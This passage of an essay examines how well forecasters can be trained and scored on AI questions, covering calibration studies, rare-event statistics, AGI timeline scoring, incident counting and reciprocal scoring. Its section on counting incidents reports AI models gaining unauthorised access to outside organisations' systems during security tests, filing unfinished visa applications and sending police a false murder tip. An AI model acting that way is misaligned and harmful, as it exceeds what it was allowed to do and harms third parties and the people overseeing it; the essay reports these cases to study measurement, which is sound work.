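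People who forecast the same question more often had better scores, which Chang and colleagues interpret as the effect of "targeted practice". That interpretation is generous, because a forecaster who returns to a question in March knows things she didn't know in January, so her score can improve even if she hasn't become more skilled. Diligence may also explain the link, since the forecasters chose how often to update.

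### The part that feedback played

The project never varied feedback. Once the first ten questions had closed, forecasters in every group could see their average Brier score, which changed as more questions closed, and leaderboards ranked them against others. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters is therefore between two groups that both received feedback. Apart from the short quiz, the training consisted of instruction. Moore and colleagues suggest that feedback may have helped people retain the training, but showing this would have required a group without scores.

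The nearest substitute is the results of the veterans, who had received a season of scores but were not measurably better than newcomers. Moore and colleagues likewise found about the same calibration among people with one, two and three years of experience, and it was good from the outset. They report some improvement between the start and end of a tournament year, but write in their discussion of limitations that they found no evidence of improvement with experience, within a year or across years.

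Moore and colleagues suggest that the benefits of experience and the fading of training might have cancelled out. If so, the gap between trained and untrained forecasters should have narrowed over time, but they found no sign that it did. It is more plausible that forecasters learned what they could from their first few scores, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, or that they were careful because they knew they would be scored. Moore and colleagues consider that knowledge crucial, and a forecaster can have it only if the question will resolve while she still cares about her score.

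The feedback may also have been less useful because a Brier score and a rank do not show in which direction a forecaster errs.

### Did training improve ability or tactics?

Forecasters in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when, so they could improve their scores by avoiding hard questions or waiting until an outcome was nearly clear. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the first two years with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability from their answers to questions of differing difficulty. In their best-fitting models, which included variables for choices like these, the effects of training and teams on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

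The original researchers disagree, arguing in the Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters must have. They had also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, which removes the advantage of picking questions that are easy for everyone. Mellers and colleagues found that training still had a significant effect after they controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and their number of updates.

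An intelligence agency might reasonably value a forecaster who knows which questions to leave to others, but the narrower measure of ability matters more for AI timelines. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive cannot switch to an easier question, and her forecast is useful only if she makes it well before the outcome is clear. The scores from the first week of each question are closer to her situation. In the second year, trained people working alone did somewhat better in that week than untrained ones, but trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams. The overall effect of training that year was significant only in the middle period.

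### Baseball, football and cancer trials

Three smaller experiments isolate training or feedback better than the tournament did. Two of them, in Stone, Luu and colleagues' *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (2023), gave people individual feedback by computer, with no coach. In one, participants predicted baseball games. In the other, they predicted whether players in a modified game of blackjack would go over the card limit. Feedback lowered confidence in both experiments compared with untrained control groups, but Stone and colleagues reported less overconfidence and better calibration as a result only in the blackjack experiment. Blackjack was the more controlled task, so the effect of the same change in confidence may have been easier to detect.

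Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, ran a college football tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. The app's calibration training was generic and did not teach them about football. The more challenging version took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. This result comes from a matching analysis, which compares participants with similar measured characteristics but cannot rule out unmeasured differences, for example in motivation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their findings a proof of concept.

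In the cleanest test of feedback, training did not significantly improve forecasts. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly assigned 148 cancer specialists to a feedback module or no module. Those in the feedback group predicted the outcomes of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. All the specialists then predicted whether ongoing trials would achieve their main goal, producing 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials. The average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without (p = 0.51). Calibration was the same in both groups, and discrimination was slightly but not significantly better with feedback.

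These specialists had little room to improve their calibration, because even the group without feedback was well calibrated. An earlier sample had more room. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists for forecasts on trials in other cancers. On average the oncologists gave the trials a 34% chance of success, close to the 40% that succeeded, but they could hardly tell the successful trials from the others. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Feedback that persuaded them to make less extreme forecasts would probably have improved their scores, but it would not have helped them identify which drugs worked.

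Training therefore seems to work only if people start out overconfident. The Good Judgment Project's untrained volunteers and Friedman's officials were both overconfident, and both groups improved after a warning. The amount of feedback also matters, because five trials can show little about a specialist's habits beyond a large error.

Neither condition explains all the results, since Martin and Mandel's repeated feedback failed on quiz questions, where overconfidence is common. A facilitator doesn't seem essential either, because Friedman's officials and the football forecasters improved without one. Most of the successful programmes included some direct instruction or unusually challenging practice, though the automated feedback of Stone and colleagues may be an exception. There is better evidence for telling people how to change their forecasts than for only showing them their scores.

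### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Advocates of feedback often point to professions that receive a lot of it. Mellers and colleagues cite studies showing excellent calibration among meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players predicting whether they will make a contract (win the number of tricks they bid), and racetrack bettors predicting winners. All three groups make similar judgments repeatedly and soon get a clear answer.

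By contrast, Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in a study Tetlock published in 2005 were overconfident by 12 points on average and lacked timely, unambiguous feedback. The experts also lacked training in probabilities, practice in using them, and rewards for accuracy, so neither their overconfidence nor the meteorologists' success shows the effect of feedback alone.

Unlike political forecasters, meteorologists have physical models and long records for the places they forecast, and tomorrow's weather resembles many earlier days. An expert bridge player can see some of the cards and knows the rules that govern the rest. Both can learn which signs go with which outcomes, so part of the apparent benefit of performance feedback may come from knowing the subject. People who judge badly may also give up bridge or leave meteorology, which would make the remaining experts look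 better even if none had learned from feedback.

The Good Judgment Project's calibration curves show that people can be well calibrated on varied political questions without a meteorologist's stock of similar cases. The tournament's newcomers were well calibrated before they had received much feedback. The curves are better evidence than the project's Brier scores, which Moore and colleagues compare with those of meteorologists. The volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question, close to the 0.13 of meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain, but the two groups answered different questions, and a geopolitical question in its last week is often nearly settled.

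Some professionals who receive little feedback are underconfident rather than overconfident. In a study by Mandel and Barnes that Friedman cites, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East were systematically underconfident. Kelly and Mandel note that analysts seldom receive timely feedback on their performance and may hedge their judgments to avoid blame. Standard training against overconfidence could make such forecasts worse, as it did for the analysts' yes/no answers in Kelly and Mandel's experiment. A forecaster needs some record of her own past forecasts to know whether to be more or less confident.

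### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

Calibration training can carry over from one topic to another, although it did so only inconsistently in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. The Good Judgment Project offers stronger evidence, since one general course improved scores on subjects as different as papal elections and North Korean nuclear tests. The football forecasts also suggest that training carries over. Kelly and Mandel's analysts practised on general-knowledge questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and their lower confidence carried over to the test on city populations.

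Knowing a subject doesn't reliably substitute for training. Forecasters in the tournament rated their own expertise on every question, and Moore and colleagues found that these ratings were not strongly related to accuracy or calibration. A superforecaster who is new to AI may therefore still be well calibrated about it, and an AI researcher's confidence about AI is no evidence that she is well calibrated.

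However, the tests cover a narrow range of questions. IARPA avoided events it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, because it considered them too easy. It also wanted questions that would resolve within a reasonable time, generally less than a year, and the average question was open for 114 days. The project's good calibration was therefore mostly on uncertain events in the near future. That is little help in judging whether someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance should have said 0.1% or 5%. None of these experiments trained people on quick questions and then scored them on ones that took decades.

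In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts forecasting long-term outcomes in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 points, while people forecasting short-term outcomes outside their fields were overconfident by only about 3. The groups differed in both expertise and time horizon, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the longer horizon. The results do show that a small error on short-term questions doesn't guarantee a small error on long-term ones.

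A person trained on questions that resolve quickly will probably claim certainty less often when she forecasts AI, and look for comparison classes before settling on a number. The caution should help if she would otherwise have been overconfident. The comparison classes will be harder to use, because she has to decide whether AGI belongs with past inventions, past predictions about AI or something else, and these may suggest very different dates. On questions that resolve every few months, she could try several classes and see which gives the best forecasts, but her training gives her no such test for the date of AGI.

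## How much a rare or late event can teach

Forecasters get little feedback on the most important questions about AI. A catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, so a forecaster can misjudge its probability for decades without seeing one. AGI may also be decades away, which would delay feedback on forecasts of its arrival date. Smaller questions resolve sooner, but many depend on the same developments, so their scores provide less independent information.

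### Rare events

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and events of this kind happen 3% of the time. The probability that none of the 100 happens is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Her record would then look flawless, although she had understated the probability of each event by a factor of three. More often at least one event happens, but that would not be strange if 1% were right, since it would still happen 63% of the time.

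A dependable check needs a rule, set in advance, for how many events count against her. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of faulting a forecaster who is right and want an 80% chance of catching one who is wrong (80% power). By a common approximation based on the normal distribution, this requires about 240 questions. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, warn that such approximations are unreliable for probabilities near zero, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 260. The rule is then to fault her if six or more of the 260 events happen. On average, 2.6 would happen if the true rate were 1%, and 7.8 if it were 3%. With only 100 questions, a test with the same 5% limit would catch her error about one time in three.

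Testing smaller probabilities takes many more questions. As a rule of thumb, if n independent questions pass without an event, the rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced an event at least 95% of the time. So 100 questions without an event support a claim that the rate is below 3%, but a claim that it is below 0.1% would need 3,000. The IARPA tournament left out such unlikely events, so its questions can't be used to test that claim.

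Earthquake forecasters have the same difficulty even with much more data. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 map cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, a figure chosen to resemble the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. They compared the correct forecast with one a third as high, and preferred a forecast only if the confidence interval for the difference in expected scores excluded zero. They could not choose between the two 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. This test is stricter than the one above because the data must show which forecast scores better, not just conflict with one of them.

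A question about an AI catastrophe provides only one case to score. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. If none occurs, the first gave a probability of 0.90 to what happened and the second gave 0.99. The likelihood ratio, 0.99 divided by 0.90, is 1.1, so even after a wait of more than seventy years, the outcome would barely favour the second forecaster. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the ratio would be only 1.009.

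### What a small error costs

The forecaster who says 1% when the rate is 3% pays an expected Brier penalty of (0.01 − 0.03)² = 0.0004 per question. Her expected logarithmic penalty is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013

The logarithmic penalty is about 33 times as large, but luck also moves the logarithmic score more, so the larger penalty doesn't mean that 33 times fewer questions are needed. Relative to someone who says 3%, she loses 1.1 points each time an event happens and gains 0.02 each time one doesn't. With the Brier score, she loses 0.039 and gains 0.0008.

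When forecasts stay the same across cases, the number of events is the only feature of the outcomes that affects either score, as Serafini and colleagues point out. A set of 100 questions with a true rate of 3% has about a one in five chance of producing no events or just one, and the worse forecaster then wins on both scores. With exactly two events, the forecasters tie on the Brier score and the better one wins on the logarithmic score.

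The Brier and logarithmic scores differ more in which errors they penalize most. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400 because it is closer to the truth (0.001 away instead of 0.0015). Yet the forecast of zero rules out an event that can happen, while 1 in 400 is a reasonable estimate of a small probability. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score and judge forecasts by the probability they gave to the observed outcomes, which amounts to using the logarithmic score.

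The logarithmic score suits decisions about disasters better, because an official who uses 1% instead of 3% makes the expected loss three times too small, even though the figures differ by only two percentage points. But a few observations can dominate a logarithmic score, which Serafini and colleagues list as a problem in comparing earthquake forecasts. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 0.01% chance, her penalty is 9.2 points, about the same as for 13 questions answered with 50%, so her ranking may depend on one unlucky question.

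An improper score can be worse than an insensitive one. Some earthquake researchers had ranked forecasts with a score modelled on betting, in which forecasters win each other's stakes. One version of the comparison above used a third forecast, five times too high, as a reference. In a third of cases, the betting score picked the forecast that was three times too low, and it almost never picked the correct one.

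### Asking people for small probabilities

Scoring also assumes that a person has a definite small probability in mind. Research reviewed in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* finds that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. One cause is an end-of-scale effect. If the right answer is 0.1%, a person can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only a tenth of a point, so careless errors raise the average estimate.

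Some of the overestimation may be sensible. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that estimates of rarer events have smaller absolute errors but larger relative ones. In 100 trials, an event with a 50% chance happens about 50 times, give or take 5, an error of 10%. An event with a 3% chance happens about three times, give or take 1.7, an error of 57%. Seeing no events in 100 trials does not show that the probability is zero, and caution may justify an estimate well above the observed frequency.

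The wording of the question can matter more than either effect. In a survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance), and then filled in the X in "1-in-X". Their median probability of human extinction before 2100 was 1 in 15 million. People from the same sample had given far higher probabilities under another method. The examples may have helped respondents use very small numbers or led them to think very small numbers were wanted. There is no outcome against which to check which answers were better.

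A partial remedy is to test the forecasters. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader's comment on the tournament, proposes measuring how reliably each person handles small probabilities and giving more weight to those who do it well. Researchers could use risks with known frequencies to test who can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, although a person who can do this may still be wrong about AI.

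### Correlated questions

A forecaster might try to make up for the missing large events by answering many smaller questions about AI. This works well only if the answers are independent. Suppose that n questions are equally variable and that every pair has a correlation of r, where 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, is therefore

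n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 40/12.7, or about three. Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. Even at a correlation of 0.05, 40 questions give an effective sample size of about 14, and adding more can't raise it above 20. Matching the 260 independent questions of the earlier test would require an average correlation below 0.004.

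Correlation between outcomes can have a large effect on a calibration record. Someone who correctly gives 50% to each of 40 independent questions will typically see between 42% and 58% of the events happen. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, the typical range is 22% to 78%. If 75% of the events happened after a fast year for AI, she might conclude that she should raise her probabilities, even though the result came from that year and not from a lasting habit of setting them too low. An unexpectedly slow year could then make her look overconfident about progress.

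The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real correlation between AI questions is hard to measure. The same surprises affect all the questions that resolve in a given year, so estimating it takes many years of results. Questions from other fields are less correlated and would raise the effective sample size, but they test the forecaster's general calibration rather than her understanding of AI.

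Weather forecasters allow for this problem when they compare systems. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, compared two systems that forecast when rivers would reach flood level at eight places in one Australian catchment. Because the same rain can flood several of the places, the researchers averaged the eight scores each time the systems issued forecasts, which left 665 comparisons instead of more than 5,000. They also used a statistical test that accounts for the similarity between successive forecasts. One system was still significantly better. Someone comparing AI forecasters could likewise average the scores on all the questions that depend on one development, but might be left with only a handful of comparisons.

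### Scoring a date before it arrives

A forecaster's AGI timeline can be scored before AGI arrives, because it gives a probability to every period, including the years that have already passed without AGI. Statisticians call a waiting time right-censored when they know only that it is longer than the time observed so far, as with a patient who is still alive when a study ends.

Let F(T) be the probability she gave to the event happening by date T, when someone checks the forecast. Let f(t) be her probability density at date t, which is roughly the probability per year around that date. Taggart and colleagues give a logarithmic score for this situation. Written so that higher is better, it is

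ln(1 − F(T)) if the event has not happened by T

ln f(t) if it happened at an earlier date t

If an event has not happened by date T, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to later dates. If she gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and it does not, her score on that day is ln(0.8), or −0.22. Someone who gave it a 60% chance would score ln(0.4), or −0.92.

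Scoring only the forecasts whose events have already happened rewards the wrong forecasters. Taggart and colleagues showed this with imaginary forecasters who predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. Their score averages Brier-style squared errors over all possible dates, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Only products that failed within 4 months | All products, first 6 months | All products, first 12 months |
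|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Expects failures too early | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Expects failures too late | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Correct, but with less information | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |

About 21% of the products failed within four months. On those products alone, the forecaster who always expected failure too soon scored better than the one whose forecasts were correct. When the researchers included the products still working, the correct forecaster scored better. A list of AI predictions that have come true has the same bias, because it leaves out the early predictions that are still unfulfilled.

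The table also shows that an early lead may not last. The forecaster who expected failures too late was ahead of the one with correct but less detailed information after six months, but behind after twelve. Each score covers only the period observed so far. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores of this kind can identify the right distribution only over the dates that observation can reach. Two people whose AI forecasts match until 2030 will get identical scores until then, even if one expects AGI in 2031 and the other thinks it will never come.

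Taggart and colleagues show that medians and ranges can also be scored before the event, even when the forecast includes a chance that it never happens. They show that average dates cannot be scored early, because an average depends on every later date. A forecaster who adds a small chance that AGI takes a thousand years can move her average by decades while hardly changing her median. Surveys meant to produce testable timelines should therefore ask for medians or probabilities by given dates.

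Censoring causes a further problem when observation ends for a reason connected with the event. For their main results, Jonkers and colleagues assume that, once known background factors are taken into account, the time when observation ends gives no additional information about when the event would have happened. A forecasting site would violate this assumption if it cancelled questions about an AI test because models were about to pass it. The cancelled questions would look like questions where nothing was about to happen, although the event was close.

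With enough cases, people can use feedback to correct forecasts of when an event will happen. Taggart and colleagues took a weather model's forecasts of when the wind at Botany Bay, in Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots. They compared the 2023 forecasts with what happened, and used the results to turn the 2024 forecasts into ranges meant to contain the true time half the time. The average error score fell from 6.02 to 2.66 hours, partly because a range replaced a single time. The wind reached the threshold in 73% of the daily periods in 2023, which gave them many cases to learn from, and the researchers note that rarer events would require more data. People forecasting when AGI will arrive have only one period to learn from, and it has not ended yet.

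### What a quiet year shows

Suppose that at the start of 2026 one forecaster's median date for AGI was the end of 2029 and another's was the end of 2047. The later date matches the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, and the earlier one is close to the date of about 2030 that they report for Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. For simplicity, assume that each forecaster gives AGI a constant yearly chance of arriving, provided it has not arrived already. That chance is about 16% for the first forecaster and 3% for the second.

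| Quiet until the end of | Probability from early forecaster | Probability from late forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 84% | 97% | 1.15 |
| 2028 | 59% | 91% | 1.5 |
| 2035 | 18% | 73% | 4.1 |
| 2041 | 6% | 60% | 9.7 |

If 2026 ends without AGI, the evidence favours the late forecaster by only 1.15 to 1. Someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should then trust the late one 54% to 46%. After three years without AGI, the split would be about 60% to 40%. The ratio would take 16 years to reach 10 to 1, and most decisions that depend on who is right will have been made long before then.

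Even the arrival of AGI would not settle which forecaster had the better timeline. If it came at the end of 2028, the ratio of the two densities would favour the early forecaster by about 3.6 to 1. The ratio could favour her by at most 5.5 to 1, if AGI arrived at the very start. That is useful evidence, but weaker than a few dozen ordinary forecasts can provide when their outcomes are independent.

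These figures assume a constant yearly chance, but many people who expect AGI around 2030 think the chance rises as AI improves. If the early forecaster had given AGI only a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, a year without it would favour the late forecaster by 1.02 to 1. A narrow forecast is easier to test. If someone had given a 90% chance to AGI by the end of 2026, against the late forecaster's 3%, a year without AGI would favour the late forecaster by almost 10 to 1.

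Forecasters also revise their dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030, and they consider such revisions healthy. A fair score has to count the earlier forecast as well as the new one, or a forecaster could avoid any penalty by choosing a later date every year. But the scores of ten yearly forecasts of the same event are closely correlated, because they all depend on one outcome.

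### Counting incidents

Smaller incidents are more common than disasters, so forecasters can predict how many will happen in a given period. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible count, and her logarithmic score depends on the probability she gave to the actual count. Counts are informative because the relative error in the estimated rate falls as incidents accumulate. If incidents are independent, the standard error is about 58% of the estimated rate after three incidents and about 10% after 100.

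Researchers can sometimes forecast rare behaviour without having seen it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured the probability that a model would produce telltale keywords about 19 substances in response to different queries. The researchers used random samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how often queries in wider use would push that probability above a threshold. They could do this even when no query in the sample had crossed the threshold, because the model's probabilities showed how close each one came. Nobody has a similar measure of how close society has come to an AI catastrophe.

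Counts of real incidents are harder to use, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident and then find each one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). In August, it found a batch of transcripts that the review had missed, while gathering material for METR, the organisation investigating the incidents. SecurityWeek reports that this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

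One extra case can change which forecast does better. Suppose two people had forecast the number of such break-ins for January to July 2026, one expecting three and the other six, and both used the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. The July total of three is 2.5 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. The revised total of four is only 1.3 times as likely, and a fifth break-in would put the higher forecast ahead.

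The total also depends on how people group events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that lists the three break-ins as one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry is dated 1 September, although the break-ins took place between April and July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department site, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report. A question about "the number of AI incidents" has no definite answer unless it specifies how to count such cases.

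A count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities for them. Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. Four in the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later scanned is one in 120 million. The second rate is thousands of times lower because the wider scan had a different denominator, not because the models became that much safer. Similarly, a company that runs twice as many tests may have twice as many incidents even if its models are equally safe.

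### Late discovery

Some incidents are not counted until months after they happen. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Two days later, Anthropic made the case public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

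Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police had the tip in their records but had not noticed it, because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anyone who counted July's known incidents at the end of September would have missed it. A forecaster who had correctly expected the incident would have scored worse on that count than one who had not, and would have been misled by the feedback.

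Statisticians can correct for delay if they know how long discovery usually takes. If half of all incidents become public within three months, they should roughly double the count for a period that ended three months ago. For AI incidents, the delays are uncertain. The false tip took 83 days to become public, and the January break-in took more than seven months. Because these delays come only from incidents that somebody found, the correction cannot include those that nobody ever finds, and their share may change as companies search more carefully.

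Changes in reporting can look like changes in danger. Fortune reports that Anthropic began its first review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. One disclosure led to several more, so the counts for different companies are not independent. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October US officials began requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. Reported incidents could rise under that rule even if the true number stayed the same.

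Fixing a question's terms in advance can avoid some of these problems. For example, forecasters could predict how many outside organisations' systems a named company's models entered without permission in the first half of 2027, counting only cases that the company publishes by the end of that year. They could also predict the number per million test runs with internet access. The extra six months would catch many late discoveries but delay feedback. Forecasters would get a clear score, but they would partly be predicting how hard the company looks for incidents and how much it publishes. Someone could become well calibrated on such questions by learning the company's reporting habits, without learning much about how often its models misbehave.

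## What can stand in for a missing outcome

Forecasters can check a prediction about AI incidents against a count at the end of the year, but they may wait decades to check a forecast of AGI, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Researchers have therefore tried scoring such forecasts against something they can observe sooner, such as a panel's verdict, other people's forecasts or an early sign of the event. The resulting score measures how well the forecaster predicted the substitute rather than the event itself.

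### A panel or a named judge

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

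A vote takes much less work than testing a system in every occupation. But panelists may apply the definition differently, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) itself gives a second definition in a footnote, which refers to "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile. The institute has planned its surveys only through 2028, so someone would have to reconvene a panel for a vote in 2050, and its members might understand AGI differently by then.

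The answers are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if the vote happens. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of a majority by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The tournament used a single judge for one of its questions, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question will be easy to resolve, but a good answer has to allow for the judge's mistakes:

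P(judge says yes) = P(AGI) × P(yes if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(yes if no AGI)

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030. She thinks Bostrom would affirm it 72% of the time if it existed and 2% of the time if it did not, so she forecasts a 9% chance that he will affirm it. Another gives AGI a 3% chance but expects Bostrom to be quicker to announce it, with probabilities of 90% and 6.5%, so his forecast is also 9%. They will get the same score even though their probabilities for AGI differ by a factor of three.

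Mistaken announcements matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance, and expects the judge to recognise it 90% of the time if it arrives and to announce it wrongly 2% of the time if it doesn't. She should then forecast an announcement at about 3%, and more than two-thirds of that figure comes from the chance of a mistake. If the judge does announce AGI, she can't tell from her bad score whether she misjudged AI or the judge. A panel depends less on one person's quirks, but its members may all make the same mistake.

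### A predicted vote is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The institute scored answers by their squared error, which makes the average of the two possible votes, weighted by their probabilities, her best answer:

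0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% ≈ 28%

With a score based on absolute error, her best answer would have been 10%, the likelier of the two votes. Conversely, someone certain that progress will be moderate could answer 23% if she expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it.

Election forecasts cause the same confusion. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) gives the example of a candidate with a forecast vote share of 52%, give or take 2 points, whose chance of winning the popular vote is 84%. Barnfield and colleagues (2025) note that converting vote shares to probabilities precisely requires the variance of the estimates. LEAP asked panelists only for the expected shares, so nobody could work out their probabilities from their answers.

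The institute's researchers defended the form of the question. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which description came true, so a direct question about progress could not be scored objectively, but a vote can be counted. They also trust the panel more than any single member, and a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast the other members' votes. They added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so one question out of 18 had little effect on them.

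The institute nevertheless corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot show what the respondents had in mind, and at least one superforecaster said that he misread the question. One critic proposed asking people for both their own probability of rapid progress and their forecast of the vote. Researchers could score only the vote forecast, but they would no longer have to guess people's own probabilities from it.

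### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does not require knowing whether the event happened. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer she comes. The organisers can pay her within weeks, even if the question is about the next century.

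When a forecaster is rewarded for matching other forecasters' answers, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth, if she expects them to look for the truth. But people can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these agreements is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

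If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and everyone believes that people who do it will arrive at the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament continued to disagree about AI risk despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100, from any cause, a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. A participant who wanted a reciprocal prize should therefore have answered 6% if the organisers compared her with the experts and 1% if they compared her with the superforecasters.

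### Testing reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the second, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the winners were drawn at random, without scoring. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the average error of the third group, so more negative numbers are better.

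| Group | Error of best estimates | Error across five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both worked better than no scoring. But when forecasters gave five percentiles of their distribution, those scored on outcomes did significantly better (p = 0.03). Giving percentiles is closer to what an AI timeline requires.

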